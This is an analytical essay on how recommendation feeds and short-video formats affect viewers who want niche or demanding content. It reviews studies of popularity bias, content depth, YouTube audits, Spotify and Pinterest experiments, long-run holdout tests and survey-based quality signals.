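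This would still affect the lecturer if the ranking formula weighted the average more heavily than the total. Metricool found that the number of ads shown on YouTube videos fell by 51%, and suggested that viewers were leaving before the later ad breaks. If so, makers of long videos could be earning less from ads even with larger audiences.

Metricool's rise in long-form views and Jones's fall from 150,000 views per video to 60,000 cover different channels and periods, and both could be right if a few channels are taking a larger share of views. If ten channels each averaged 150,000 views per video, and nine then fell to 60,000 while the tenth rose to 1.5 million, the overall average would rise by more than a third. A documentary with mass appeal could benefit from such a shift, but most makers of niche content would lose views.

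View counts also overstate the share of viewing time that goes to short video. In *Tube Trends*, Cassillo reports data from the video analytics company Tubular showing that Shorts received over 75% of YouTube views in 2025, but he cautions that short video had not clearly overtaken longer video in watch time. If people spent an average of 30 seconds on each Short and five minutes on each longer video, Shorts would have 75% of the views but only 23% of the viewing time. The true averages may be quite different, but with any plausible averages, Shorts would have a much smaller share of viewing time than of views.

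None of these figures compare people who have Shorts with similar people who don't. YouTube could make that comparison with a holdout group that doesn't get Shorts, and could check separately whether people who mostly watched lectures before Shorts kept doing so.

### When extra space helps

Adding something to a home screen does not necessarily harm the people who already use it. *Distributional Treatment Effects of Content Promotion* (Yasui, Oka and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of who benefits. It covered about 4.3 million users over four weeks at ABEMA, a Japanese streaming service with more than 30 million weekly users. A randomly chosen tenth saw promotions for ABEMA's own programmes at the top of the home screen, while the rest saw advertisements there. The researchers measured how long people watched each promoted series.

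| Promoted series | Average minutes per user without promotion | Change with promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, separate 46-minute episodes | 0.24 | +6% |
| Sports highlights, five-minute clips | 0.04 | +8% |
| Reality series A, eight 40-minute episodes | 0.66 | +9% |
| Reality series B, similar format | 1.40 | No clear change |

The averages are tiny because most users watched none of any given series. Some people who started the five-minute sports clips went on to watch more of them. People who tried the comedy tended not to watch a second episode, perhaps because nothing carried over from the first. The important events in the first reality series came at the end, and promotion increased viewing well into the later episodes. The second reality series attracted viewers, but most stopped early.

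Yasui and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that short content benefited most from promotion. Reality series A gained as much as the clips in relative terms, and in absolute terms it gained about 3.5 seconds per user, compared with 0.2 seconds for the clips. The results suggest that a prominent place on the screen can help a long series if its story gives people a reason to continue. A service that gives its best space to clips may therefore lose viewing that long work would have attracted.

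The experiment tested promotion, not the addition of a new format. The reported results do not show whether people watched less of other programmes, so some of the gains may be viewing that moved from elsewhere on ABEMA. All four series were light entertainment, and people who tried a lecture might not keep watching.

Reddit, a site of discussion communities, provides a closer test of adding a separate tab. In June 2018 it added a News tab alongside the existing feeds in its iPhone app, but not in its Android app. The tab showed everyone the same popular posts from selected news communities. Moehring (2022), in *News Feeds and User Engagement*, compared 12,419 iPhone users with 13,710 Android users. If commenting on news rose by two percentage points among iPhone users and by one point among Android users, for example, this method would attribute the one-point difference to the tab. It assumes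 that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is consistent with their behaviour in the year before the launch.

The tab increased the share of people commenting in news communities each month by 3.3%. The rise was over 20% for politics, about 15% for technology and more than 80% for business, which started from a low level. People also commented on a wider range of subjects. Moehring found no clear fall in the quality of comments, judging by their votes, length and tone. The increases were largest among people who were already active on Reddit, so in this case existing users did not lose out to new ones.

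Moehring also found no change in commenting in political communities that the tab left out, which suggests that the tab had not simply moved discussion between communities. The study measured only comments, so it could have missed people who read more news, or less of something else, without commenting. Its users were also unusually committed, since Moehring could identify their phones only because they had posted in a community about Reddit's apps.

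Reddit's tab differed from a feed of short clips in ways that probably matter. Its editors chose communities that had active moderators and required accurate headlines, and nothing played automatically. Even so, commenting on science did not clearly increase, and the gains were generally larger for subjects that were already popular on Reddit. A tab that ranks posts by popularity gives the most space to what most people already like, so a tab for readers of specialised material would have to choose its posts differently.

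## What measurements show about viewers with niche or demanding tastes

To learn how feeds affect viewers with niche or demanding tastes, a researcher would have to identify such viewers in advance, change their feeds and check whether they were better off. Published studies do only parts of this. Some identify people with unusual tastes but test recommenders on old records of what those people chose. Audits examine a working service but use automated browsers instead of people. A few experiments change what real people see but mostly report averages across all participants.

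### People who prefer unpopular films, music and books

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, used a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. They called a film popular if it was in the most-rated fifth. Their niche users were the 20% of people with the smallest share of popular films in their records, and more than half of what these people had rated was unpopular. For each group, the researchers compared the films people had rated with the ten films a recommender suggested:

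change in popularity = (popularity of suggested films − popularity of rated films) / popularity of rated films

*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) measured a film's popularity as the share of all users who rated it. All four personalised methods it tested suggested films that were more popular than the ones people had rated, and the increase was largest for niche users. Even fans of blockbusters got suggestions whose popularity poorly matched that of the films they had rated.

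Part of the difference between groups comes from how the measure is calculated. Suppose everyone is recommended the same ten films, each rated by 30% of users. That is a 50% increase in popularity for people whose own films average 20%, and a 200% increase for people whose films average 10%. Giving everyone the same list is poor personalisation, but the measure does not show whether niche users disliked the films. A low figure is not always good either, since a random list would contain plenty of obscure films and hardly anyone would want it.

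A better test is how accurately a recommender predicts a part of each person's record that researchers have hidden from it. Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, ran this test on 3,000 Last.fm users: the 1,000 whose listening overlapped least with everyone else's, the 1,000 whose listening overlapped most, and 1,000 in the middle. Personalised methods did not raise the popularity of recommended music clearly more for one group than another, which the researchers attribute to the much larger catalogue of 352,805 artists. But all four methods were least accurate for the least mainstream listeners.

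The size of that gap depends on which groups are compared. The most accurate method predicted how much a person had played an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Its average error was 38.5 for the least mainstream listeners, only slightly higher than the 37.3 for the most mainstream, but well above the 30.6 for those in the middle. People in the middle group had played about 715 artists each, compared with around 500 in the other groups, so the system had more data to learn from.

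In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by leaving out people who had listened to very little or a great deal. They compared 2,074 listeners with unusual tastes and 2,074 with more mainstream ones, this time predicting plays of individual tracks. The best method's error was 57.8 for the first group and 54.8 for the second, a small but statistically significant difference.

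The researchers also sorted the unusual listeners' music by sound into four clusters, which they named after folk, hard rock, ambient and electronica. Ambient was the smallest cluster, with 7,629 tracks, and hard rock the largest, with 92,798. Yet ambient fans got significantly more accurate predictions than hard-rock fans. Ambient fans were also the most likely to play music from the other clusters, while hard-rock fans were the least likely. With only four groups, this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it fits the earlier argument that a feed can infer a rare taste if it is connected with other things a person likes, as it might be for the engineer if she also watches documentaries about dams.

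### When niche users get better predictions

*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* gives accuracy figures for three more datasets: book reviews on Amazon, business reviews on Yelp, and places people visited and recorded on a service called Gowalla. Half of all users are niche by the paper's definition. The recommender suggests 20 items to each user, and its score is the share of the user's choices hidden from it that appear among those 20.

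| Data | Niche users | Compared with | Result for niche users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm artists | 1,000 least mainstream | 1,000 most mainstream | Error 3% larger |
| Last.fm artists | 1,000 least mainstream | 1,000 in the middle | Error 26% larger |
| Last.fm tracks | 2,074 with unusual tastes | 2,074 more mainstream | Error 5% larger |
| Amazon books | Half of users | All users | Share found 10% lower |
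| Yelp businesses | Half of users | All users | Share found 1% higher |
| Gowalla places | Half of users | All users | Share found 11% higher |

Location probably explains the result for Gowalla. A café in a small town is unpopular across the whole service, but it is easy to predict that the town's residents will go there. Unpopular items may not be hard to recommend if the few people who choose them have a lot in common.

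The size of the gap also depends on the recommendation method. The Amazon and Gowalla figures in the table come from LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of connections between users and items. The share of niche users' book choices that LightGCN found was 10% lower than the share for all users. With a simpler, older method, it was 44% lower. In the same study, giving extra weight in training to active users and unpopular items raised niche users' scores by an average of 23% with the older method, but by at most about 4% with LightGCN. A better model may therefore remove much of the gap measured with a worse one.

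Even a company that cares only about the majority has a reason to keep users with niche tastes happy. Highly active users with niche tastes made up about a quarter of users in the three datasets but produced 38% to 45% of the records. When the researchers added data from different groups to a model trained on a random sample of users, data from this group improved overall accuracy the most in all three datasets.

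Books are perhaps the closest of these subjects to demanding video. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that most of the methods it tested were less accurate for readers with niche or varied tastes. It also found that, for about 83% of readers, at least a fifth of the books in their records were unpopular. Since liking some unpopular things is normal, a study that groups people by the popularity of what they like may reveal little about really rare tastes. The niche groups in these studies range from just under 1% to 50% of the users the researchers could choose from, whereas the earlier examples assumed that one person in 100,000 wants talks on bridge failures.

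"Niche" can also describe a subject rather than an item. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no correlation in film data between the popularity of a person's films and the popularity of their genres. Someone who watches only the most famous silent films has a niche taste in genre but not necessarily in films. The engineer may prefer the best-known talks on bridges. A study that sorted people by the popularity of individual videos could then group her with viewers who share none of her interests.

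### What old records leave out

Accuracy tests cover only items that a person has already found. Researchers hide some of these items and check whether the recommender predicts them. Suppose the engineer has watched ten videos, all about home repair, because the feed never showed her a talk about bridges. If the recommender predicts the two videos that a researcher hides, it gets a perfect score, even though it has missed the subject she would enjoy most. Good results for niche users in these tests are therefore evidence only of how well the recommender serves tastes they have already had a chance to act on.

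Simulations can track how a recommender changes as it learns from its own suggestions, but they rely on assumptions about how people respond. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) ran eight recommendation methods repeatedly on four public datasets. Over time, some of the methods concentrated their suggestions more on popular items. Ranking less popular items higher could reduce this concentration, and the reduction could last as the methods were retrained.

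In each round of the simulation, every user picked one of 30 suggestions at random and usually rated it about four out of five. Even a user who had loved obscure films was as likely to pick a blockbuster as anything else on the list. The simulation shows how the methods behave when people take whatever they are offered, so it is a poor guide to viewers who skip what they dislike.

### How deep are recommended short videos?

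Popularity doesn't measure how difficult content is. Deng and colleagues' scale of content depth comes closer to doing so. It draws on theories of learning, including a standard ranking of mental tasks from remembering to creating. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Name | What the video does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Affect | Amuses, impresses or creates a mood | A bridge collapses to dramatic music |
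| 1 | Point | States a fact or opinion without explaining it | "This is the country's worst bridge" |
| 2 | Concept | Explains a single idea | What a suspension cable does |
| 3 | Procedure | Shows how to do something | How inspectors check a cable for rust |
| 4 | Mechanism | Explains causes and how parts interact | How wind twisted a bridge until it broke |
| 5 | Judgement | Weighs evidence or rival explanations | Whether rust or overloading caused a collapse |
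| 6 | Model | Develops a principle that applies elsewhere | How to spot structures that depend on a single part |

Five people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology scored a sample of videos. The researchers compared six language models' scores with these human scores and chose Qwen3.7-Max, which gave exactly the same score 78% of the time. They used it to score about 150,000 videos from a public dataset, based on each video's caption, category and speech transcript. Most videos were at the lowest level or had too little text to score.

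The scores seem to measure more than subject or length. A video's category accounted for about a quarter of the variation in depth, and padding a transcript with meaningless words rarely changed its score. But the model relied partly on the category. When the researchers relabelled 46 deep videos with a category typical of shallow ones, the scores of 12 changed by one or two levels.

Deng and colleagues then trained 13 recommenders on records of what people had watched in one week. Each recommender suggested 20 videos per person, and the researchers scored the list as follows:

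depth of a list = 100 × average level / 6

A list with two videos at level 4 and 18 at level 0 has an average level of 0.4 and scores about 6.7, which is close to what the recommenders achieved.

| Method | Smaller dataset | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.90 | 6.59 |
| The 13 recommenders | 6.22 to 8.12 | 6.70 to 7.59 |
| The recommender that best predicted viewing | 7.38 | 6.89 |

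Deng and colleagues conclude that recommenders consistently favour shallow videos, but their results give little sign of a bias against depth and suggest that depth has little effect on which videos recommenders select. The recommended lists were shallow, but so were random ones, because most of the available videos were shallow. On the full dataset, all 13 recommenders selected slightly deeper videos than random choice did. The recommender that best predicted what people would watch did so on both datasets.

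A feed that ignores depth could still be bad for someone who wants it, because it will mostly show that person whatever is common. Deng and colleagues' averages do not separate viewers by taste, so they do not show whether this happened. Suppose one recommender gives everyone a list that scores 7, while another gives the 5% of viewers who want depth lists that score 60 and everyone else lists that score about 4.2. Both average about 7, but the second serves those viewers far better.

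The recommenders were also research models rather than the feeds of working services. Even the best found fewer than 4% of the videos that people went on to watch, compared with fewer than 0.1% for random choice. The viewing records came from a service that had already chosen what to show, so they reflect its ranking as well as people's tastes.

Videos that the language model could not score counted as zero. About 11% of the full dataset had no transcript, and other videos had speech too short or garbled to use. A silent demonstration of how a bridge sways in the wind, for example, would score zero for depth. This makes the absolute scores too low. It doesn't necessarily make the recommenders look worse than random choice, because both drew on the same videos, but it could hide a difference between the two if they chose unscored videos at different rates.

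### News and entertainment on YouTube

Audits record what a real service recommends, so they don't have to rely on research models. In *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, Huang and Yang (2024) analysed 1,738,065 recommendations that another team had collected in 2019. That team used an automated browser with no account or viewing history to open popular videos about 20 times each and record which video YouTube listed as "Up Next". YouTube usually plays this video automatically unless the viewer turns autoplay off.

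Huang and Yang sorted the videos by the category that the uploader had chosen. After a news video, the next was entertainment 18% of the time. After an entertainment video, the next was news only 3% of the time. To find out where this would lead, they used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. If news and entertainment were the only categories, their shares would settle when equal numbers of viewers moved each way:

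share watching news × 0.18 = share watching entertainment × 0.03

Entertainment would then have six times the share of news. Adding the other categories brings the ratio down to about three.

| Category | Long-run share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Music | 27.2% |
| Entertainment | 16.3% |
| Cars and other vehicles | 14.9% |
| Sport | 8.8% |
| News and politics | 5.1% |
| Science and technology | 4.8% |
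| Education | 2.6% |

The ratio depends on how the categories are grouped. Merging everything except news and entertainment into a single category lowers it to about two. If entertainment also includes music, sport, games, film and comedy, it rises to nearly nine.

The figure for cars shows that recommendations can keep a viewer on a specialised subject. The video after one about cars was also about cars 97% of the time, so a viewer who followed every recommendation would watch about 33 in a row (1 / 0.03). Cars therefore get a large share in the model even if few videos on other subjects lead to them. A travel video was followed by another only 5% of the time. The engineer would need to find only one bridge talk if they were recommended like car videos, but would have to search again after each talk if they were recommended like travel videos.

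The audit is strong evidence about what YouTube recommended in 2019 to a browser with no history, but much weaker evidence about either viewer. The engineer's feed would draw on years of her viewing. Real viewers also do not always accept the next video, and their feeds reflect more than the last video they watched. The long-run shares are not adjusted for how many videos each category contains, so entertainment may appear more often partly because there is more of it. Whether a video is news or entertainment also does not reliably show how demanding it is. In Deng and colleagues' data, most of the variation in depth was within categories.

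Audits of Shorts have found a similar drift. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) followed recommendations from videos about the South China Sea dispute without logging in. Recommendations for Shorts moved towards engaging and less varied material sooner than those for long videos did. A larger audit started with more than 2,100 videos about that dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and general subjects, and followed 50 recommendations from each. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* reports that the political videos tended to lead to entertainment, and that the tone shifted from neutral or angry to joyful or neutral. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube Shorts algorithm shows significant bias toward entertainment content new study finds*,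 this happened even when the simulated viewer watched the political videos in full.

That last result matters more than the drift because, in a full-screen feed, watching to the end is one of the few ways viewers can signal interest. It suggests that someone who wanted more on a serious subject might have trouble getting it by watching alone. But losing angry political clips is not clearly a loss. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the political tweets in the newest-first feed, and a test with automated browsers cannot show whether viewers would welcome the change.

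Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran 8,600 automated accounts that imitated users and found that deliberately influencing YouTube's recommendations led to more news. The mix that a new browser receives is therefore a starting point, and people with different histories may receive a very different mix.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

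*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested personalisation on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries for two weeks in 2019. None had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. All saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, Spotify filled the row with the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same sex, age group and country. For the other, a model chose ten podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details.

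The personalised list increased the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9% compared with the popular list, which is a reasonable stand-in for majority taste. Nearly all of the gain came from people who would not have tried any podcast from the popular list. Holtz and colleagues estimate that these people played about 1.5 podcasts each, while those who would have listened anyway played 0.08 fewer each than they would have with the popular list.

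This is the clearest evidence that personalisation helps people whom a popular list does not suit. Some of the new listeners may have had unusual tastes and found nothing they wanted on the popular list, while others may have had common tastes that differed from those of most people their age. The average does not show which explanation is right.

Holtz and colleagues also measured how varied each person's listening was, using 13 podcast categories and a formula called Shannon entropy:

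diversity = −Σ share of category × ln(share of category)

Someone who plays only comedy has a diversity score of 0. An even split between comedy and news scores 0.69, and a 90/10 split scores 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average diversity score was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations, but the variety of listening across different people was 6% higher.

Personalisation can narrow what each person listens to while making people's choices differ more from one another. Suppose a popular list leads two people to play one comedy podcast and one news podcast each, so both have the same varied diet. With personalised lists, the first person plays two comedies and the second plays two science podcasts, so each listens to only one category and they have nothing in common. We would expect this pattern if personalisation were separating tastes, as its defenders hope.

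The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the rise in listening. Personalisation changed who played podcasts, so the researchers were comparing two different sets of people and do not treat the result as causal. The new listeners played only about 1.5 podcasts each, so their listening could not vary much. Lower diversity may also be no loss to the engineer, who might be happy with only bridge talks. It would matter more to the nurse if a feed showed him nothing but clips because he had watched some.

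Personalisation has not separated tastes in every experiment. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in which recommendations made people's choices more alike, even though each person's own choices stayed as diverse as before or became somewhat more so. That could happen if four specialists kept watching their own subjects and a recommender added the same hit to each of their lists. Holtz and colleagues think the results differ because the studies used different measures, algorithms and services.

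Spotify's test was also simpler than recommending videos in a feed. The row disappeared as soon as a person played or followed a podcast, and its contents did not change during the experiment, so the system could neither correct its errors nor make them worse. Podcast categories also don't indicate difficulty, since an educational podcast may be an easy quiz or a long course in statistics.

### The experiment that is missing

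No published experiment appears to have followed people who prefer demanding material through a change to their feed. A video service could run one with its existing tools.

1. Before changing anything, the service would identify people who want demanding material. Viewing history would miss anyone whose feed had never offered it, so the service would also survey a random sample of users and recruit volunteers through evening classes and professional societies.
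2. It would randomly assign them to the existing feed, a feed without short clips, or a feed that reserved a few places for deep videos on subjects they had chosen.
3. For at least a year, it would record which videos each feed offered, what people watched, how they rated their viewing the next day and whether they left.

The analysis would keep people like the engineer separate from people like the nurse, for whom ratings would matter more than viewing time.

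Researchers running the experiment would also need to report these viewers' results separately. Suppose a service gives a new feed to a million people and keeps a million on the old one. One in 100 wants demanding material, and the new feed lowers the share of these people still active after a year from 80% to 78%, without affecting anyone else.

| Result reported for | People in each group | Fall in share still active | Standard error |
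|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |
| People who want demanding material | 10,000 | 2 points | 0.57 points |

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. Across all users, the fall is only a third of the standard error, so the company would almost certainly miss it. Among the people affected, the fall is about three and a half times the standard error, so the company would very likely detect it. The company can make the second comparison with the same users if it recorded what each of them wanted before the test began.

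Outside researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment with a browser extension, like the one Milli and colleagues used to collect tweets. They would need to persuade people to keep it installed for months, and it could not collect data from the apps where people watch most short clips. Even the full experiment, like an ordinary launch test, would not detect the loss of any talks that lecturers stopped making, because every group would lose them.

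## Whether quality signals correct the problem over time

A company that wants to keep viewers for years has a reason to avoid a feed they will tire of. If sensational videos eventually drive viewers away, the company should learn to show fewer of them without pressure from regulators or critics. The researcher Jonathan Stray, interviewed for Tech Policy Press's *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, says there is a "pretty good argument" that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it.

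Most platforms already include quality signals in their ranking formulas. Some of the best evidence that these signals improve retention comes from two experiments whose early results were misleading.

### Two experiments that changed direction

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to rank them lower. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues attribute these figures to the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

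Goodrow's 2021 post for YouTube appears to describe the same test. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months but doesn't mention the early fall. If 0.5% is an average for the whole period, the rise must have been larger by the end to offset the first few weeks. Neither account is independent, since both come from someone who helped build the system.

Facebook tested the opposite by removing several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout". The terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. After one month the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%. After two years it was less active than other users.

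The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document of 2019, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give a size for the early gain but only a direction for the later loss. Facebook's main feed probably also changed a good deal in two years. If the company added better quality terms for everyone else, the later gap may partly reflect those additions. (The tests that Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes are different: they exempt a small sample of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement.)

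Neither experiment is well documented, but their results agree. One company added a penalty and the other removed some penalties, and in both cases the feed with less clickbait or tabloid material did better in the end.

### Why a two-week test can give the wrong answer

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought an effect rarely changes from positive to negative, or the reverse, between a short test and a long one. They also suspected that published research exaggerates the problem, because reversals make interesting stories.

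Netflix reviewed 200 past tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But two months may be too short to detect a slow loss of trust. A 5% rate of disagreement would also change 500 decisions a year at a company that runs 10,000 tests annually, though many of those decisions might involve effects too small to matter.

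The specialists named changes to content quality as one of three cases where reversals are more common, along with pricing and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave. As evidence, Sigerson and colleagues cite the YouTube and Facebook experiments, so their paper does not independently confirm those results. They add two other examples. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. When Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, they put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

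The Bing example shows why such effects take time. A misleading headline gets a click immediately, but the reader has to be disappointed several times before trusting the feed less, and may take even longer to stop opening it out of habit. On social media, according to the specialists, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users.

Suppose a company demotes clickbait and immediately loses 0.5% of its watch time. People also begin to visit more often, which will eventually add 1%. Each month brings half of the remaining gain. These figures are invented, but they produce a reversal like YouTube's.

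| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Gain from extra visits | Net change in watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.5% | +0.28% | −0.22% |
| One month | −0.5% | +0.5% | 0 |
| Three months | −0.5% | +0.88% | +0.38% |
| One year | −0.5% | +1% | +0.5% |

A team that decided after two weeks would cancel a change that was good for the company. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

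Short tests also over-represent very active users. A daily user is certain to appear in a one-week test, but someone who opens the service on one random day a month, perhaps for a long documentary, has less than a one in four chance of appearing.

At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Such tests take extra work, because engineers have to maintain two versions of the product, and they leave some users without an improvement. Teams also tend to stop a test early when the effect is very large, so the tests that run long are unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Their view that reversals are rare therefore rests largely on professional experience.

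Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdout experiments that last at least 12 months. Such experiments would have detected YouTube's reversal and might have detected Facebook's.

### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

Item-level surveys, unlike quality signals, can distinguish between viewers, because a platform can ask the retired engineer whether she valued a talk that most people would dislike. Few people answer surveys, however, so platforms have to predict the answers:

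1. The service asks a small random sample of viewers about a particular item.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from the item's content, the viewer's history and reactions such as likes.
3. The model predicts an answer for every viewer and candidate item.
4. The ranking formula includes this prediction as another term, with its own weight.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper used surveys in this way. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all answers were positive and the model marked half of the videos as likely to please, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of the marked videos got a positive answer, compared with 40% of the rest.

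Over millions of recommendations, that difference could make a feed noticeably better. It is a much less reliable guide to one person's reaction to one video. Part of the error may come from the answers, since people do not always rate the same thing the same way. The platform also said that some of its predictions were better.

Rare tastes are harder to survey. If a service asks about one viewing in 1,000 and one person in ten replies, a bridge talk with 20,000 viewings will get about two answers. The model that predicts survey answers must base the rest of its estimate on other videos and other viewers. Several platforms found that their model was more accurate for some subjects or users than for others, and suggested collecting extra answers where it did badly, which a platform could do for lectures.

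Surveys have an advantage for niche videos because people can rate only what they have watched, so most of the ratings will come from people who chose the video. Random sampling also prevents the few users who like and comment on everything from supplying most of the data.

YouTube told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys along with shares, likes and dislikes. Goodrow's 2021 post explains the survey. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data.

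Valued watch time is a better measure than watch time alone because it excludes viewing that people rate poorly, such as an hour rated at two stars. But it hardly distinguishes between what viewers like and what they love. If the engineer gives five stars to a 20-minute bridge talk and four to a 30-minute home repair video, the repair video contributes more valued watch time. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried to address this with a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between.

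Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The nurse would recognise the problem, but a survey about each video might not detect it, because a viewer could honestly give every video four stars and still regret spending the evening watching them.

To detect that, a service would have to ask about the whole visit. YouTube has asked people what was wrong with their homepage that day. The options in 2023 included too much clickbait, too many celebrities and too few new topics, but none of those listed was about depth. Overall satisfaction ratings are also hard to change. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018 to favour interaction between friends, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%.

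Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention. In Cunningham's experience at platforms, most survey answers closely follow engagement, and people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time. Surveys may therefore correct a feed less than their wording suggests. Facebook had more success with a question about whether people would like to see more posts like this one, which apparently improved retention and many measures of quality.

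### Deeper use and returning users

Engineers at Pinterest, a service where people browse and save images, looked for early signs that someone would become a regular user (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these people were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

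Saving images and exploring a series of related ones were good signs, even after the researchers adjusted for how many images people saw and how they usually behaved. Glancing at many different subjects became a bad sign after the same adjustment. The median time before returning was also about 2.7 hours shorter for people whose visits lasted more than 20 minutes than for people with shorter visits.

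This evidence is observational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Redecorating a kitchen, for example, will lead someone both to save many pictures of kitchens and to return the next day, whatever the ranking does.

Pinterest then ran randomised tests, which are better evidence of cause and effect. Engineers added a prediction of whether an image would lead to further saves, downloads or similar actions later in the visit. The number of visits with a meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and weekly active users by about 0.1%. The tests of the main feed lasted three to four weeks, so they do not show whether the gains continued.

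These results suggest that a company can profit by looking beyond the next click. They provide little evidence about demanding content, because "deep" here refers to what people do with an image, and a person can spend an hour exploring and saving undemanding images, such as pictures of birthday cakes.

### Average retention mostly reflects the majority

Pinterest's engineers lowered the scores of images that users were likely to close within a second of opening them. Overall results for the main feed improved, but the engineers later found that use and retention were falling among less active users. They lowered the limit for those users to half a second and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test, the trends were positive for both less active and more active users.

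Pinterest found the loss because it compared active and less active users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes often affect users quite differently depending on their age, country or level of use, though other platforms rarely saw large differences. A company can easily sort its users by age or country, but it is much less likely to have a category for people who want demanding material, especially if the feed has never shown them any.

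Even a perfect measurement of retention would not necessarily help viewers who want demanding material. Suppose they make up 1% of users, and 90% of all users are still active after a year. A new feed raises that figure to 90.1% for the other 99% but lowers it to 82% for this 1%. Average retention rises by about 0.02 points. A company that cared only about the average would keep the new feed, and a ten-year test would give it no reason to switch back. The model of the exploring policy PEAR predicts that a more patient company will be more willing to explore but will still neglect the rarest tastes.

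Removing clickbait may not help viewers who want demanding content. If a homepage has ten places and three go to clickbait, demoting the clickbait opens those three to the next-ranked videos. A lecture ranked twelfth will now appear, but one ranked twentieth will not. The open places may well go to comedy sketches that aren't clickbait, which would improve the feed for most people.

The two long-run experiments worked because clickbait disappoints people. Cunningham distinguishes such low-quality material from what he calls sensitive material, which includes nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. Demoting low-quality material usually improves retention, but demoting sensitive material often reduces it. Like sensitive material, easy entertainment gives viewers what they expect, so they have no reason to lose trust in the feed. Neither experiment addressed whether people leave after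 several years of watching it.

Facebook prioritised retention in a similar conflict. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* reports that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", then demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed and did not reduce visits. If the first test was short, the loss might have reversed later, as it did at YouTube, but Facebook would have had to accept fewer visits in the meantime to find out.

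Companies have reasons besides retention to use quality signals. Advertisers, app stores, regulators and journalists all object to some kinds of content, and YouTube says that advertisers often refuse to appear beside videos that nearly break its rules. The existence of quality signals is therefore weak evidence that companies would adopt them without outside pressure. That pressure is also unlikely to help the engineer, since advertisers seldom object to videos for being too easy to follow.

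A stronger argument for self-correction is that a company has a reason to protect its creators if it wants a good supply of videos in five years. Cunningham believes Facebook drove away people who made original work by letting copies of it spread, and that many of them began posting on other services. Ordinary launch tests miss the benefit of protecting creators, as they miss much of the benefit of exploration.

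Companies can also improve a feed for people at the extremes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2021 paper describes a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than the average across all users. A company could choose to use the same approach to show deeper content to the 5% of viewers who most want it.

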